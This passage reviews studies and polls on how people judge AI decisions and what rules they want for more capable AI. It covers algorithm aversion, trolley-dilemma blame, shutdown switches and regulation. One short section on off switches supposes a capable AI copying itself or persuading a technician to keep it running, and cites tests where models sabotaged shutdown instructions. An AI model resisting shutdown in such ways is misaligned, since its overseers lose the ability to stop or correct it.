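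Li and colleagues come closer to measuring the effect of capability because they looked at how people in each study perceived the AI itself. Where people saw the AI as more capable than humans, acceptance was 0.475 higher, after allowing for other features of the AI, the task and the participants. This was the largest effect of any AI feature they examined. But it rests on only 21 of the 287 results, and the comparison group mixes studies of less capable AI with studies that didn't specify how capable the AI was.

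Among other parts of capability, a wider range of tasks seems to help, since general-purpose systems gained 0.278 over specialised ones. Reliability, defined as consistent results with few errors, had no significant effect (−0.078). People may care less about the error rate itself than about whether the AI does better than the human they would otherwise rely on. The analysis did not include the size of the AI's output.

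Systems that carried out decisions themselves scored 0.335 lower on acceptance than systems that only gave advice. If a company replaced an advisory program with one that outperformed its staff and also acted alone, adding the two effects would give a net gain of only 0.14 (0.475 − 0.335), less than a third of the gain from capability alone. This sum assumes that the effects don't depend on each other, which the researchers did not test. But it suggests that if a survey lets people imagine a capable AI as an autonomous one, its results could hide most of the effect of capability.

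The trend over time is harder to interpret. Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion faded most in judgements of performance and competence, which is consistent with people noticing that AI had improved. But people had also become more used to AI, and researchers had switched to studying new kinds of system. The reviews also disagree about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to AI with a physical body, while Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for algorithms.

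Aversion to AI still appears in newer work. *Me vs. the machine?* reports a survey of 283 people who rated ten topics from 0 (AI advice preferred) to 100 (human advice preferred). The average was 63, and people preferred AI advice only for technology and software, which scored 46. They wanted human advice most for dating and relationships. This fits Qin and colleagues' theory, although the survey can't show whether people thought AI would be bad at dating advice or didn't want it from a machine.

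### When the machine outperforms the doctor

A direct test of capability has to vary the performance of the same machine. Bigman and Gray (2018) did this in Study 9, the last in *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*. Most of the paper's medical studies used the same case. A car has hit a child called Jason, who will probably be paralysed. An operation could repair his spinal cord, but it has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a human, Dr Jones, or a computer system, HealthComp, has to decide whether to operate.

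Earlier studies in the series had shown that people object to the machine deciding even when it makes the same decision as the doctor, with the same result. Participants rated how permissible it was for each to decide, on a scale from 1 to 5. When Jason died, HealthComp scored 1.9 and Dr Jones 2.8. When the operation succeeded, they scored 2.7 and 3.4. So expecting a worse result from the machine wasn't people's only reason for objecting.

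In the study of expertise, 201 people chose whether the doctor or HealthComp should decide. When both had a success rate of 75%, 7% chose HealthComp. When HealthComp's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose HealthComp. A 20-point advantage therefore outweighed most people's preference for a human, although 28% still chose the doctor.

In a second version, by contrast, expertise had no significant effect. Each participant read about only one decider, with a success rate of 75% or 95%, and rated how permissible it was for that decider to make the choice. Everyone also read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. The machine with a 95% success rate scored slightly lower than the doctor with a 75% rate (2.63 against 2.94), but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.067).

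Bigman and Gray take this as a sign of how hard the aversion is to overcome, and suggest that expertise matters only when a direct comparison makes it obvious. Another reason for caution is that expertise didn't significantly help Dr Jones either. Almost everyone would prefer a doctor who succeeds 95% of the time to one who succeeds 75% of the time, so the rating was probably a poor measure of how much people value skill. The word "permissible" may have led participants to think about who has the right to decide, and even a brilliant passer-by lacks the right that an average doctor has.

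The two versions may therefore measure different things, and both matter for a survey about more capable AI. People who compare deciders side by side, as participants did in Bansak and Paulson's experiment on courts and loans, will tend to weigh performance heavily. People who consider a single AI may think mainly about whether a machine should make the decision.

Many people would rather have AI advise a human than make the decision itself. When Bigman and Gray gave 100 people the added option of Dr Jones advised by HealthComp, 64 chose it, 32 chose Dr Jones alone and 4 chose HealthComp alone. They did not combine this option with the difference in success rates, so we don't know how many people would still insist on a doctor having the final say if the doctor's changes usually made the decision worse.

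### Whether a machine should sacrifice one to save several

Research on the moral rules people expect AI to follow mostly uses the trolley dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one person. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015), 316 people judged either a human or a robot in such a dilemma. They expected the robot more strongly than the human to sacrifice one person, and blamed the robot more than the human if it didn't. They blamed humans more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing.

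People can judge machines more harshly than humans and still apply the same rule to both. The invented scores below show the difference between harsher judgment and a different rule, with blame running from 0 to 100.

| | Blame for sacrificing one | Blame for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 40 | 25 |
| Machine, same rule but harsher judgement | 55 | 40 |
| Machine, different rule | 35 | 45 |

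In the second row, people blame the machine 15 points more whether or not it acts, but still think that doing nothing is better. In the third row, they think the machine should make the sacrifice. Only the third row shows a different principle for AI conduct, and it roughly matches what Malle and colleagues found. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, by Malle and Scheutz, reports three further studies in which people again blamed robots more for doing nothing and humans more for acting.

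Studies have not always found that people judge robots and humans differently. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by Komatsu and colleagues in which neither the agent nor the action affected how wrong people thought the behaviour was. But the clearest differences that Malle and colleagues found were in blame rather than wrongness. Komatsu later compared Japan and the United States with Malle and Scheutz. Their paper, *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (2021), reports similar patterns of blame in the two countries, and people again blamed robots more than humans for refusing to make the sacrifice. Komatsu's work as a whole is therefore not good evidence against a separate rule for robots.

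Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence against it. In their first experiment, 195 students read about a railway worker or an AI program that either diverted a trolley or let it run. Whether or not the trolley was diverted, students blamed the AI more than the worker (44 against 32 on a 100-point scale) and thought it less moral (53 against 62). This result fits the harsher judgement in the second row of the table, not the different rule in the third.

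The second experiment used the footbridge dilemma. The 194 participants rated pushing someone in front of the trolley as far less moral than doing nothing (38 against 64), and it made no significant difference whether a human or an AI did it. So people may tolerate a machine that diverts danger towards one person, but they don't appear to think it's always acceptable for a machine to harm one person for the sake of several.

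*Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) reports two experiments with 254 and 269 participants. People preferred human drivers to AI as decision-makers, and they generally preferred decisions that served the greater good. So a person can want a human to decide and still favour the same kind of decision from an AI.

The word "expect" is ambiguous in all this research. People who expect a robot to sacrifice one person may think it should, or may only be predicting that a machine will count lives. Myers and Everett studied this distinction in moral advice, in four preregistered studies with 2,604 people. People expected AI advisers to be more utilitarian (more willing to accept harm for a better overall result), yet distrusted advisers who were. According to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral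 advice*, trust depends on the kind of moral reasoning an AI uses as well as on its accuracy. The blame scores of Malle and colleagues are better evidence of what people want, because blaming a robot for doing nothing implies that it ought to have acted.

People may also want something different when the outcome affects them. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Bonnefon and colleagues in which people approved of self-driving cars that sacrifice their passengers for the greater good, and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers. Most participants in the trolley studies are onlookers with no stake in the outcome, so they have no temptation to favour themselves. But they are not asked to imagine being the one person on the side track, as they would be behind a veil of ignorance.

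Even a clear preference for robots that save the greater number wouldn't show that people want an AI to follow the maximising principle in a tree harvest. The trolley dilemma tests whether an agent may cause harm to prevent more of it. Like the self-driving car cases, it doesn't involve a choice between helping the worst-off and maximising the total.

### Competence or a mind

Bigman and Gray think people object to machines making moral decisions because they see too little mind in them. They divide mind into agency, the ability to think and plan, and experience, the ability to feel. In the scenario where Jason died, participants rated the doctor, Dr Jones, 4.1 out of 5 for agency and 4.0 for experience. They rated the machine, HealthComp, 2.3 for agency and 1.1 for experience. Once the researchers controlled for these ratings, the gap in permissibility between the doctor and the machine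 was no longer statistically significant.

This doesn't prove that the lack of a mind caused the objection. People may have rated the machine's mind lower because they had already decided that it shouldn't choose. Participants in that study also read that HealthComp was "totally lacking in emotional compassion". When the researchers removed such wording and gave the operation a happy ending, perceived agency still helped to explain the gap, but perceived experience no longer did so significantly. The agency questions were about whether HealthComp could communicate, think and plan. These abilities are close to competence, so some of the evidence for perceived mind may be evidence for perceived competence.

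Experiments that try to make a machine seem to have feelings are a better test of the explanation based on experience, and they give it little support. Bigman and Gray had 240 people listen to HealthComp, which said either in a flat voice that it had no emotions or in an expressive voice that it did. The expressive version raised ratings of experience from 1.1 to 2.0, but permissibility ratings hardly changed (2.3 to 2.4, not significant). The researchers suspect that the emotional machine also unsettled people, which may have cancelled out any benefit.

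*Feeling or thinking?* is one of the few studies here that compare two AI systems. Participants were more averse to a customer service AI that focused on feelings than to one that focused on thinking (5.5 against 4.5). The study involved questions about an online course, not life-and-death decisions. But Li and colleagues found something similar across all the studies they collected, where human-like features lowered acceptance by 0.376.

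Perceived competence therefore explains more of the evidence on who should decide than perceived mind does. Raising HealthComp's success rate increased support for it from 7% to 72%, while making it seem more emotional had almost no effect. Perceived mind may still explain part of the rest, including the 28% who stayed with a less successful doctor and the resistance to AI in personal matters.

It is much less certain which of the two explains the rule people apply. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 experiments, from which researchers concluded that people judge machines by results and humans more by intentions. That would explain why people blame a robot for letting four die, since its good intentions don't count in its favour. But it could lead to opposite predictions about a more capable AI. If people regard the AI as a better calculator,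 they may judge it even more strictly by results. If its abilities make it seem more like a person, they may start to judge it as they judge people, and object more when it sacrifices someone.

None of these trolley studies can show whether AI capability changes the principles people want AI to follow, because they compare a machine with a human rather than a weaker machine with a stronger one. A robot differs from a railway worker in ability, feelings, legal responsibility and much else, so we can't infer from these studies what would change if only the robot's ability rose.

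A stronger machine could also change people's answers without changing their rule. Trolley cases usually state that the sacrifice will work, but participants may doubt that a weak machine can predict this reliably. Suppose a participant accepts sacrificing one person only if it saves at least three others on average. If a weak machine has a 60% chance of saving four people by diverting the trolley, it saves 2.4 on average, so the participant will want it to do nothing. If a stronger machine has a 99% chance, it saves almost four on average, so the same participant will want it to act.

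## What people want for human-level and superhuman AI

The trolley studies compared a machine with a person. Some opinion polls instead compare AI with more capable AI, using similar questions for the same respondents. Most of these questions are about whether companies should build such systems, so the answers are preferences about AI policy. They can still show whether people become more cautious as AI becomes more capable. A few polls also include statements about how the AI itself should behave.

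### High-level machine intelligence

GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* offers an early comparison. It is part of a 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe on a survey of 2,000 Americans. They defined high-level machine intelligence as existing when machines can do almost every economically relevant task "better than the median human (today) at each task". They told respondents to ignore tasks that law or culture reserves for humans, such as serving on a jury. The definition specifies the range of tasks and how well machines do them compared with people, but doesn't mention autonomy or danger.

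Of the respondents, 31% supported developing high-level machine intelligence, 27% opposed it, 29% did neither and 12% didn't know. For AI in general, 41% were in favour and 22% against, according to AI Impacts, a research group that lists such surveys. Supporters therefore outnumbered opponents by 19 points for AI in general but by only 4 for high-level machine intelligence. Average support for high-level machine intelligence was also 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale (margin of error 0.04). These gaps may understate the effect of capability, since some people probably had very capable machines in mind when they answered about AI in general.

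People's attitude to AI in general had a correlation of 0.61 with their support for more capable AI, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation in that support. Their expectations about how more capable AI would affect humanity correlated slightly more strongly with support (0.69). Thirty-four percent expected it to do more harm than good, including 12% who thought the result could be extremely bad, possibly human extinction. Fear of harm may therefore explain the lower support for more capable AI, although people who dislike a technology for other reasons also tend to expect harm from it.

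### Expert-level and superhuman AI

A poll by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns for limits on AI, gives a more detailed comparison. It surveyed 2,000 US adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The table combines figures from the full report of the poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), and from the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

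| What should happen | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Total for the two cautious answers | 57% | 64% |
| "Ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| Companies should develop it in the normal way or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The share of people who were cautious was 57% for expert-level AI and only 7 points higher for superhuman AI. The share who would never allow it was 13 points higher, and support for going ahead hardly changed.

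The 7-point rise is a net change, and it understates how many people changed their answer. Of the 64% who were cautious about superhuman AI, 18% had been ambiguous about expert-level AI or in favour of it. That is about 12% of all adults. Since the total rose by only 7 points, about 5% of adults must have moved the other way, wanting expert-level AI held back but not superhuman AI. A few of them may fear losing their jobs to expert-level AI but hope for cures from superhuman AI. Others probably answered carelessly, as some of the 12% probably did too.

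The effect of capability also seems to depend on how much people know about AI. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what current systems can do and grouped them by score. Among low scorers, caution was 4 points higher for superhuman AI (49%) than for human-level AI (45%). Among moderate scorers, it was 6 points higher (64% and 58%). For high scorers, the report gives 72% for superhuman AI and 71% for human-level AI, but the 71% must be a mistake, because it makes that group's answers add up to 109%. If the correct figure is 61%, the answers add up to 99%, and the average across the three groups is about 57%, which matches the figure for the whole sample. The difference among high scorers would then be 11 points, the largest of the three groups.

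### What else changed between the two descriptions

Respondents read a description of each kind of AI, and the descriptions differed in more than capability. Expert-level AI would match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The descriptions also included critics' warnings of "significant risks" from expert-level AI and "extreme risks" from superhuman AI. The promised benefits were "many" for expert-level AI and "enormous" for superhuman AI. The description of superhuman AI added that, according to many researchers, AI could advance from expert-level to superhuman in only months or weeks.

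Autonomy may have had the opposite effect. In the description of expert-level AI, the systems are "autonomous" and carry out research and business plans without human guidance. The description of superhuman AI doesn't use that word, though it mentions systems that improve themselves. So the 7 points combine the effects of higher capability, stronger warnings, larger promises and a different emphasis on autonomy, and the poll can't separate them.

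Bryson Gillette also concludes that people were less enthusiastic about the benefits of superhuman AI, but the lists of benefits for expert-level and superhuman AI were different. For expert-level AI, 83% thought that curing diseases was a good reason to develop it. For superhuman AI, 58% said the same about "ending disease, aging, and death", but many people who want cures don't want to live forever. Where the items were comparable, the level of capability made almost no difference. Competing with other countries was on both lists, and 60% thought it a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 59% for superhuman AI. Concentration of power was on both lists of risks, in slightly different words, and 63% thought it a good reason not to develop expert-level AI, compared with 65% for superhuman AI.

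The Future of Life Institute released the poll together with a call to prohibit superintelligence. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, says that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The figure appears to count everyone except the 5% who wanted companies to develop the technology as quickly as possible. The other 95% include people who gave ambiguous answers and about 11% who would let companies develop superhuman AI in the normal way.

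### Changing the alternative

The options that pollsters offer can affect people's answers far more than the level of AI capability does. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely US voters by a think tank that studies public opinion on AI. The poll asked about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, until research proves them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Changing the alternative cut support for the ban by 42 points, six times the difference between expert-level and superhuman AI in the autumn 2025 poll.

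People were also less likely to choose a ban on a local data centre when the alternative included safeguards. The ban was worded identically in both cases, but 57% chose it over a data centre with no AI-specific rules, and 38% chose it over one with safeguards.

The AI Policy Institute also compares support for federal oversight under eight "framings". Support was lowest, at 59%, when the proposal was to test the strongest models on national-security grounds. It was highest, at 78%, when voters had to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation. Because these are different proposals as well as different wordings, the 19-point range doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

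Many people choose a middle option when independent pollsters offer one. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave Americans four options for the pace of AI development. Slowing down was the choice of 47%, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

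Also in September, 68% of US voters backed a bill to pause AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict the other two polls, because superintelligence is more capable than "powerful AI", and someone who would be content with a slowdown may still prefer the bill to no bill.

Opposition to the highest capability level remains common in newer polls. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But a poll about superintelligence alone can't show how much of the opposition is due to capability, because people also worry about AI in general. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the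 research centre NORC in which about 8 in 10 adults, answering a question that didn't specify a capability level, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

### Agreeing with both sides

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the AIMS surveys, which track American opinion on AI, morality and sentience. In a 2023 survey of 1,099 people, 62.9% supported banning artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans, and 64.4% supported banning data centres big enough to train such systems. Both statements are about smarter-than-human AI, so the results don't show whether people would also support banning weaker AI. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, which inflates support for a ban if every statement favours one.

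The same survey directly tested for agreement bias. According to the Sentience Institute, which runs the surveys, 71% agreed that they supported government regulation to slow AI development, and 37% agreed that they opposed it. These add up to 108%, so at least 8% of respondents must have agreed with both statements. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) gives the exact wording of these items, and all three of its statements about bans begin with "I support". If 8% of people also agreed automatically with the ban on smarter-than-human AI, real support would be about 55% instead of 63%. The correction could be larger, because 8% is a minimum.

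Presenting the critics' arguments made less difference. Anthis and colleagues found that 69.1% supported a six-month pause when given the arguments for it, compared with 65.9% when the pause was described from the critics' point of view.

The other questions in a survey may also affect people's answers. In 2023, Anthis and colleagues put the same statement about banning sentient AI (AI that can feel happiness or suffering) to two separate samples. Agreement was 61.5% in the main survey and 69.5% in a later one that had more questions about risks to humans. The researchers can't say whether the other questions, the later date or chance caused this 8-point rise, but it is slightly larger than the difference between expert-level and superhuman AI in the Future of Life Institute's poll.

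Other researchers found much less support for a similar ban. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 31% of the public agreed that governments should ban AI with subjective experience, 41% disagreed, and 28% neither agreed nor disagreed. "Subjective experience" may sound less alarming than "sentience". The AIMS scale also had no neutral midpoint, so people with mild or mixed feelings had to lean one way or choose "no opinion". Sentience isn't a level of capability, but people's views about bans on superhuman AI may be just as sensitive to wording and answer options.

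Vague terms add to the problem. The AIMS researchers did not define artificial general intelligence (AGI), human-level AI or superintelligence when they asked for forecasts. The median respondent expected AGI in two years, and human-level AI and superintelligence in five. Many people therefore seem to regard AGI as less advanced than human-level AI, whereas researchers often use the two terms to mean much the same thing.

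Agreement bias is probably not large enough to explain the broad support for human control. *AI Principles* (2026), a February poll of 1,004 likely US voters for the Future of Life Institute, tested this theme in two formats. 83% agreed that powerful AI must have mechanisms for prompt shutdown, and only 3% disagreed. In a forced choice, 77% preferred a statement in favour of human control and an off switch, while 11% preferred one that would let AI run with more independence for the sake of speed and scale. Giving the other side a statement of its own raised opposition from 3% to 11%, but human control still won by a wide margin. (The forced choice also covered other matters, such as honesty from AI companies, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.)

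### Three uses with different dangers

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Participants in this conjoint experiment had to choose between two proposals for regulating AI, which avoids agreement bias. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave control to either governments or companies, and set the rules at either the national or international level.

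Participants chose proposals that prioritized safety about 56% of the time and proposals that prioritized innovation about 44% of the time. This gap of 12 percentage points was roughly four times as large as the gaps for who should regulate and at what level. Participants in every country preferred safety, although the preference was not statistically significant in China.

Lundgren and Tallberg repeated the exercise for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. These uses carry very different dangers, but the preference for safety was much the same in all three. People favoured governments over companies as regulators for policing and warfare, but had no clear preference for the workplace.

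The experiment compared uses of AI, not levels of capability, and it concerned policy on AI. A more dangerous use doesn't necessarily involve more capable AI, since even a simple program can choose targets in a war. Still, the result suggests that a more dangerous setting doesn't automatically make people give safety more weight. This may be because "safety" meant different things in each setting, such as protection from unfair dismissal in an office and from being killed by mistake in a war. People who saw AI as riskier did have a stronger preference for safety. More capable AI could strengthen this preference if it also seems riskier, but the experiment didn't vary how risky the AI seemed.

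### Whether an off switch is a principle for the AI

To learn what people want a superhuman AI to do, we need statements about how it should act. *AI Principles* comes closest to providing these, but its statements mix the two kinds of rule.

| Statement, in shortened form | Agree | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Governments should prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support | 69% | Policy on AI |
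| Powerful AI must have a mechanism for prompt shutdown | 83% | Policy on AI, which may also require a principle |
| Nobody should design AI that can copy itself, improve itself on its own, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction | 76% | Policy on AI that implies a principle: do not resist shutdown |
| AI should clearly identify itself as artificial | 78% | Principle for AI conduct |
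| Society should share the benefits of AI broadly | 67% | Unclear |

The statement about the AI identifying itself is a rule it could follow directly. The third statement also implies such a rule, but people who agreed with it may have been thinking mainly of weapons of mass destruction, so the 76% isn't a reliable measure of support for accepting shutdown.

The off switch is the hardest to classify. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 86% of respondents agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch (88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans). The question didn't specify how the switch would work, but the institute describes several possibilities, including restricting access to the computing hardware, withdrawing a model from its users, and cutting the power to a data centre. If a technician can cut the power, the switch works whatever principles the AI follows.

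That may not be true of a very capable AI, which could copy itself elsewhere or persuade the technician to leave it running. Whether the off switch worked would then depend partly on whether the AI accepted being turned off. The institute cites tests in which advanced models sabotaged instructions to shut down. So even if people want the same off switch for every AI, a policy alone could provide it for a weak system, while a strong one might also have to follow a principle of accepting shutdown.

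Neither poll shows whether people want this more from a stronger AI. The AI Policy Institute asked about "the most powerful" systems and *AI Principles* asked about "powerful" ones, but neither asked the same question about weak ones. Someone who wants an off switch on a superhuman AI may also want one on a weak AI. The AI Policy Institute's poll also found that 82% didn't want companies to build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, but the institute didn't ask a matching question about less capable AI.

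None of these polls asked whether a human-level or superhuman AI should help the worst-off or produce the largest total. On the closest statement, about sharing the benefits of AI broadly, 67% agreed, 8% disagreed and 25% were unsure. The statement doesn't specify a level of capability or who should do the sharing. Someone who wants the AI itself to help the worst-off could agree with it, and so could someone who wants AI to produce as much as possible and a government to tax and redistribute the proceeds.

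## Whether news of progress changes what people want

In polls that describe two levels of AI capability, respondents are somewhat more cautious about the stronger AI, but they have to imagine both. Real AI has become much more capable in recent years, and researchers have studied how opinions change when people live through that progress, read forecasts of it or try the systems themselves. Nearly all of this research is about how much AI should decide and what governments should do, so it is only indirect evidence of which principle people want an AI to follow.

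### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), a Swiss team, surveyed the public about AI before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* compares the answers of 1,514 people from January and February 2022 with those of a new sample of 1,488 people, who were asked the same questions in July and August 2023. Because the two samples contained different people, the comparison shows how opinion in the country shifted but not how many individuals changed their minds.

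Respondents considered seven decisions: spotting fake news on a social network, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing whom to interview for a job, ending a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner. For each one, they chose the level of human control they thought best from four options, which differ in the AI's autonomy rather than its capability. The table gives the averages across the seven decisions.

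| Who should decide | Early 2022 | Mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI, with a human who always checks and can intervene | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| Only a human, without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

The share who found it "not acceptable at all" for an AI to decide also rose, from 23.9% to 30.1%, while the milder answers hardly changed. Most people still wanted humans and AI to work together in some way, but a growing minority wanted no AI at all.

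Acceptance was lowest in both years for releasing prisoners, ending therapy and hiring. By 2023, about 40% wanted only humans to make the most consequential decisions, and only about 3% would let an AI end someone's therapy without human oversight. Demand for human control also grew for decisions that did not put lives or liberty at stake. On a scale from 1 (AI alone) to 4 (only a human), the average answer rose from 2.33 to 2.58 for insurance premiums and from 2.55 to 2.81 for loans. Based on the shares in the table, the average rise across all seven decisions was only about 0.14. The increase was statistically significant for five of the seven. Acceptance fell significantly for four or five of the seven (the paper gives both numbers).

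### Why the Swiss shift can't be put down to capability

The results don't clearly show that people wanted tighter control over AI because they saw it become more powerful. ChatGPT didn't improve the software that prices insurance or assesses prisoners. The questionnaire's instructions were also to think of systems in use today "and their obvious further developments", not of machines that surpass human intelligence, like HAL 9000 in the film *2001*.

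What people pictured when asked about AI may have changed anyway. By the second survey, 96% had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it. Someone who thought of a credit-scoring formula in 2022 may have thought of a chatbot that makes things up in 2023. Baumann and colleagues mention this possibility, which would mean that people answered the same question with different technologies in mind.

News coverage is an even bigger problem. AI's share of Swiss news articles tripled over the period, and members of parliament raised the subject more often. The coverage grew largely because the technology had improved, so everyone in the second sample had lived through both the improvement and the added coverage. Many of the stories were about errors and bias. A reader of those stories might want more human control because AI seemed less reliable than they had thought, which is nearly the opposite of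 reacting to greater capability. With one survey before these changes and one after, researchers can't tell how much of the shift each one caused.

Differences within Switzerland suggest that capability wasn't the only cause. The share who wanted only humans to decide on ending therapy rose from 30% to 56% among French speakers, but only from 28% to 32% among German speakers, who could use the same ChatGPT. Baumann and colleagues think the media in the two languages may have presented AI differently, although they did not analyse the articles.

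Education made a difference too. Among people with the least schooling, the share who wanted only humans to diagnose patients rose from 17.6% to 30.9%. University graduates' acceptance of AI for diagnosis hardly changed (2.97 to 2.92 on a five-point scale).

Over the same period, support for regulating AI among local US policymakers rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). This makes it less likely that the Swiss result was specific to Switzerland, but the officials had also read a year of news about ChatGPT.

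### Telling people when human-level AI will arrive

An experiment can avoid this problem by choosing at random what news each person gets. *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (UC Merced, 2025) describes one that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran with 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI to become able to take over many kinds of jobs, including those of nurses, teachers, legal clerks and software engineers. The forecast date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group got no forecast. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, said how worried they were, and rated policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

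The abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that earlier forecast dates generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs or more supportive of any of these policies. Together, the three forecast groups were more concerned than the control group about unemployment caused by technology, but they didn't want different policies. Only the most distant forecast, 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss on its own.

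Menon and Zhang suspect that people found 2060 easier to believe than 2026. Swedish evidence from the same year fits this. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports that only 28.4% of 1,026 Swedes thought AI would ever lead to machines that do every type of job as well as humans, and those who did tended to put it more than 20 years away. However, "every type of job" is a more demanding standard than the American forecasts described.

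Americans may also have been less sceptical than Swedes. In the 2023 AIMS survey, the median respondent expected human-level AI in five years, or by 2028. A forecast of 2030 wouldn't surprise such a person, and might even be mildly reassuring. The 2026 forecast may therefore have failed because people didn't believe it, and the 2030 one because many already expected something similar. People's expectations have probably changed since 2024, so the same experiment could turn out differently now.

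Disbelief explains the policy results less well. The texts made the forecast groups more concerned on average but didn't change their support for the policies. Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". Someone who thinks the government should pay for retraining may think so whether automation is two years away or thirty-six.

Earlier experiments had mixed results. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) describes a series of studies in which Zhang changed people's factual beliefs about automation but not their policy preferences. It also cites an experiment by Gallego and colleagues in which information about the risks of technology increased support for slowing technological change. Swiss opinion moved considerably in 17 months, so if views on AI are settled, they are settled only in the sense that a short text doesn't shift them.

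People may change their views more when they imagine living through a future event than when they read about it. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested this with an AI tool that helped participants imagine a specific event. Compared with reading a short text, using the tool moved attitudes to satellite cybersecurity by 0.54 standard deviations and attitudes to science funding by 0.16. Participants in the science funding study mentioned their existing views about twice as often as those in the cybersecurity study, which may be why they moved less. The researchers also point out that the fixed 14-month wait in the science funding scenario gave people "a specific claim to reject". A forecast of human-level AI by 2026 also makes a specific claim that people can reject.

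The study's design matters more for the question of capability than either of these explanations. All three forecasts described the same AI and changed only its arrival date. The finding that the date has no effect therefore leaves open whether people would want different principles for a more capable AI. To test that, the researchers would have had to keep the date fixed and change what the AI could do by then, for instance half of a legal clerk's work or all of it. Comparing the forecast groups with the control group comes closer to such a test, because only the forecast groups read about AI this capable. But people in the control group had their own ideas about future AI, and nobody knows how capable they imagined it would be.

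### Letting people use it

Haslberger and colleagues had people try an AI system instead of reading about one. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the UK who had ChatGPT accounts. They encouraged 504 to use ChatGPT for three office tasks and asked the other 537 not to use it. The tasks were to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a complicated passage. Both groups then answered questions about AI, their jobs and social policy.

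The users were no more worried about their jobs than the control group. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial to themselves and in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some of its uses. The researchers had predicted that using AI would make people more afraid for their jobs and more hostile to the technology.

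Users also became more supportive of progressive social policy and placed themselves further to the left than the control group did. Among the policies, the effect was clearest for government-provided training and borderline for guaranteed jobs and unemployment benefits. People usually want more protection when they feel at risk themselves, but these users did not feel at risk. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that the users expected to gain from AI but thought others would lose through no fault of their own.

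That explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers hadn't registered it in advance, and they had no direct measure of concern for others. The results also differed between men and women. The whole increase in support for training came from men. Men's support for unemployment benefits rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, while women's fell by about as much, so overall support rose slightly because the sample included more men. Participants may have moved to the left partly to be consistent, because they placed themselves politically just after answering the questions on social policy.

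If the effect is real, it has some bearing on the choice between helping the worst-off and producing the largest total benefit. Seeing what a productive AI can do seems to have made some people more supportive of helping those who might lose out. But they wanted the government to provide this help, and nobody asked them what ChatGPT itself should aim for.

The experiment didn't vary the AI's capability either, only how closely people had encountered ChatGPT. Most users rated ChatGPT as useful for the tasks, and half an hour with an AI that kept getting the answers wrong might have had the opposite effect. Everyone already had an account, so the study can't show how complete beginners would react, although 23% of participants said they never used theirs.

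### Opinion up to late 2026

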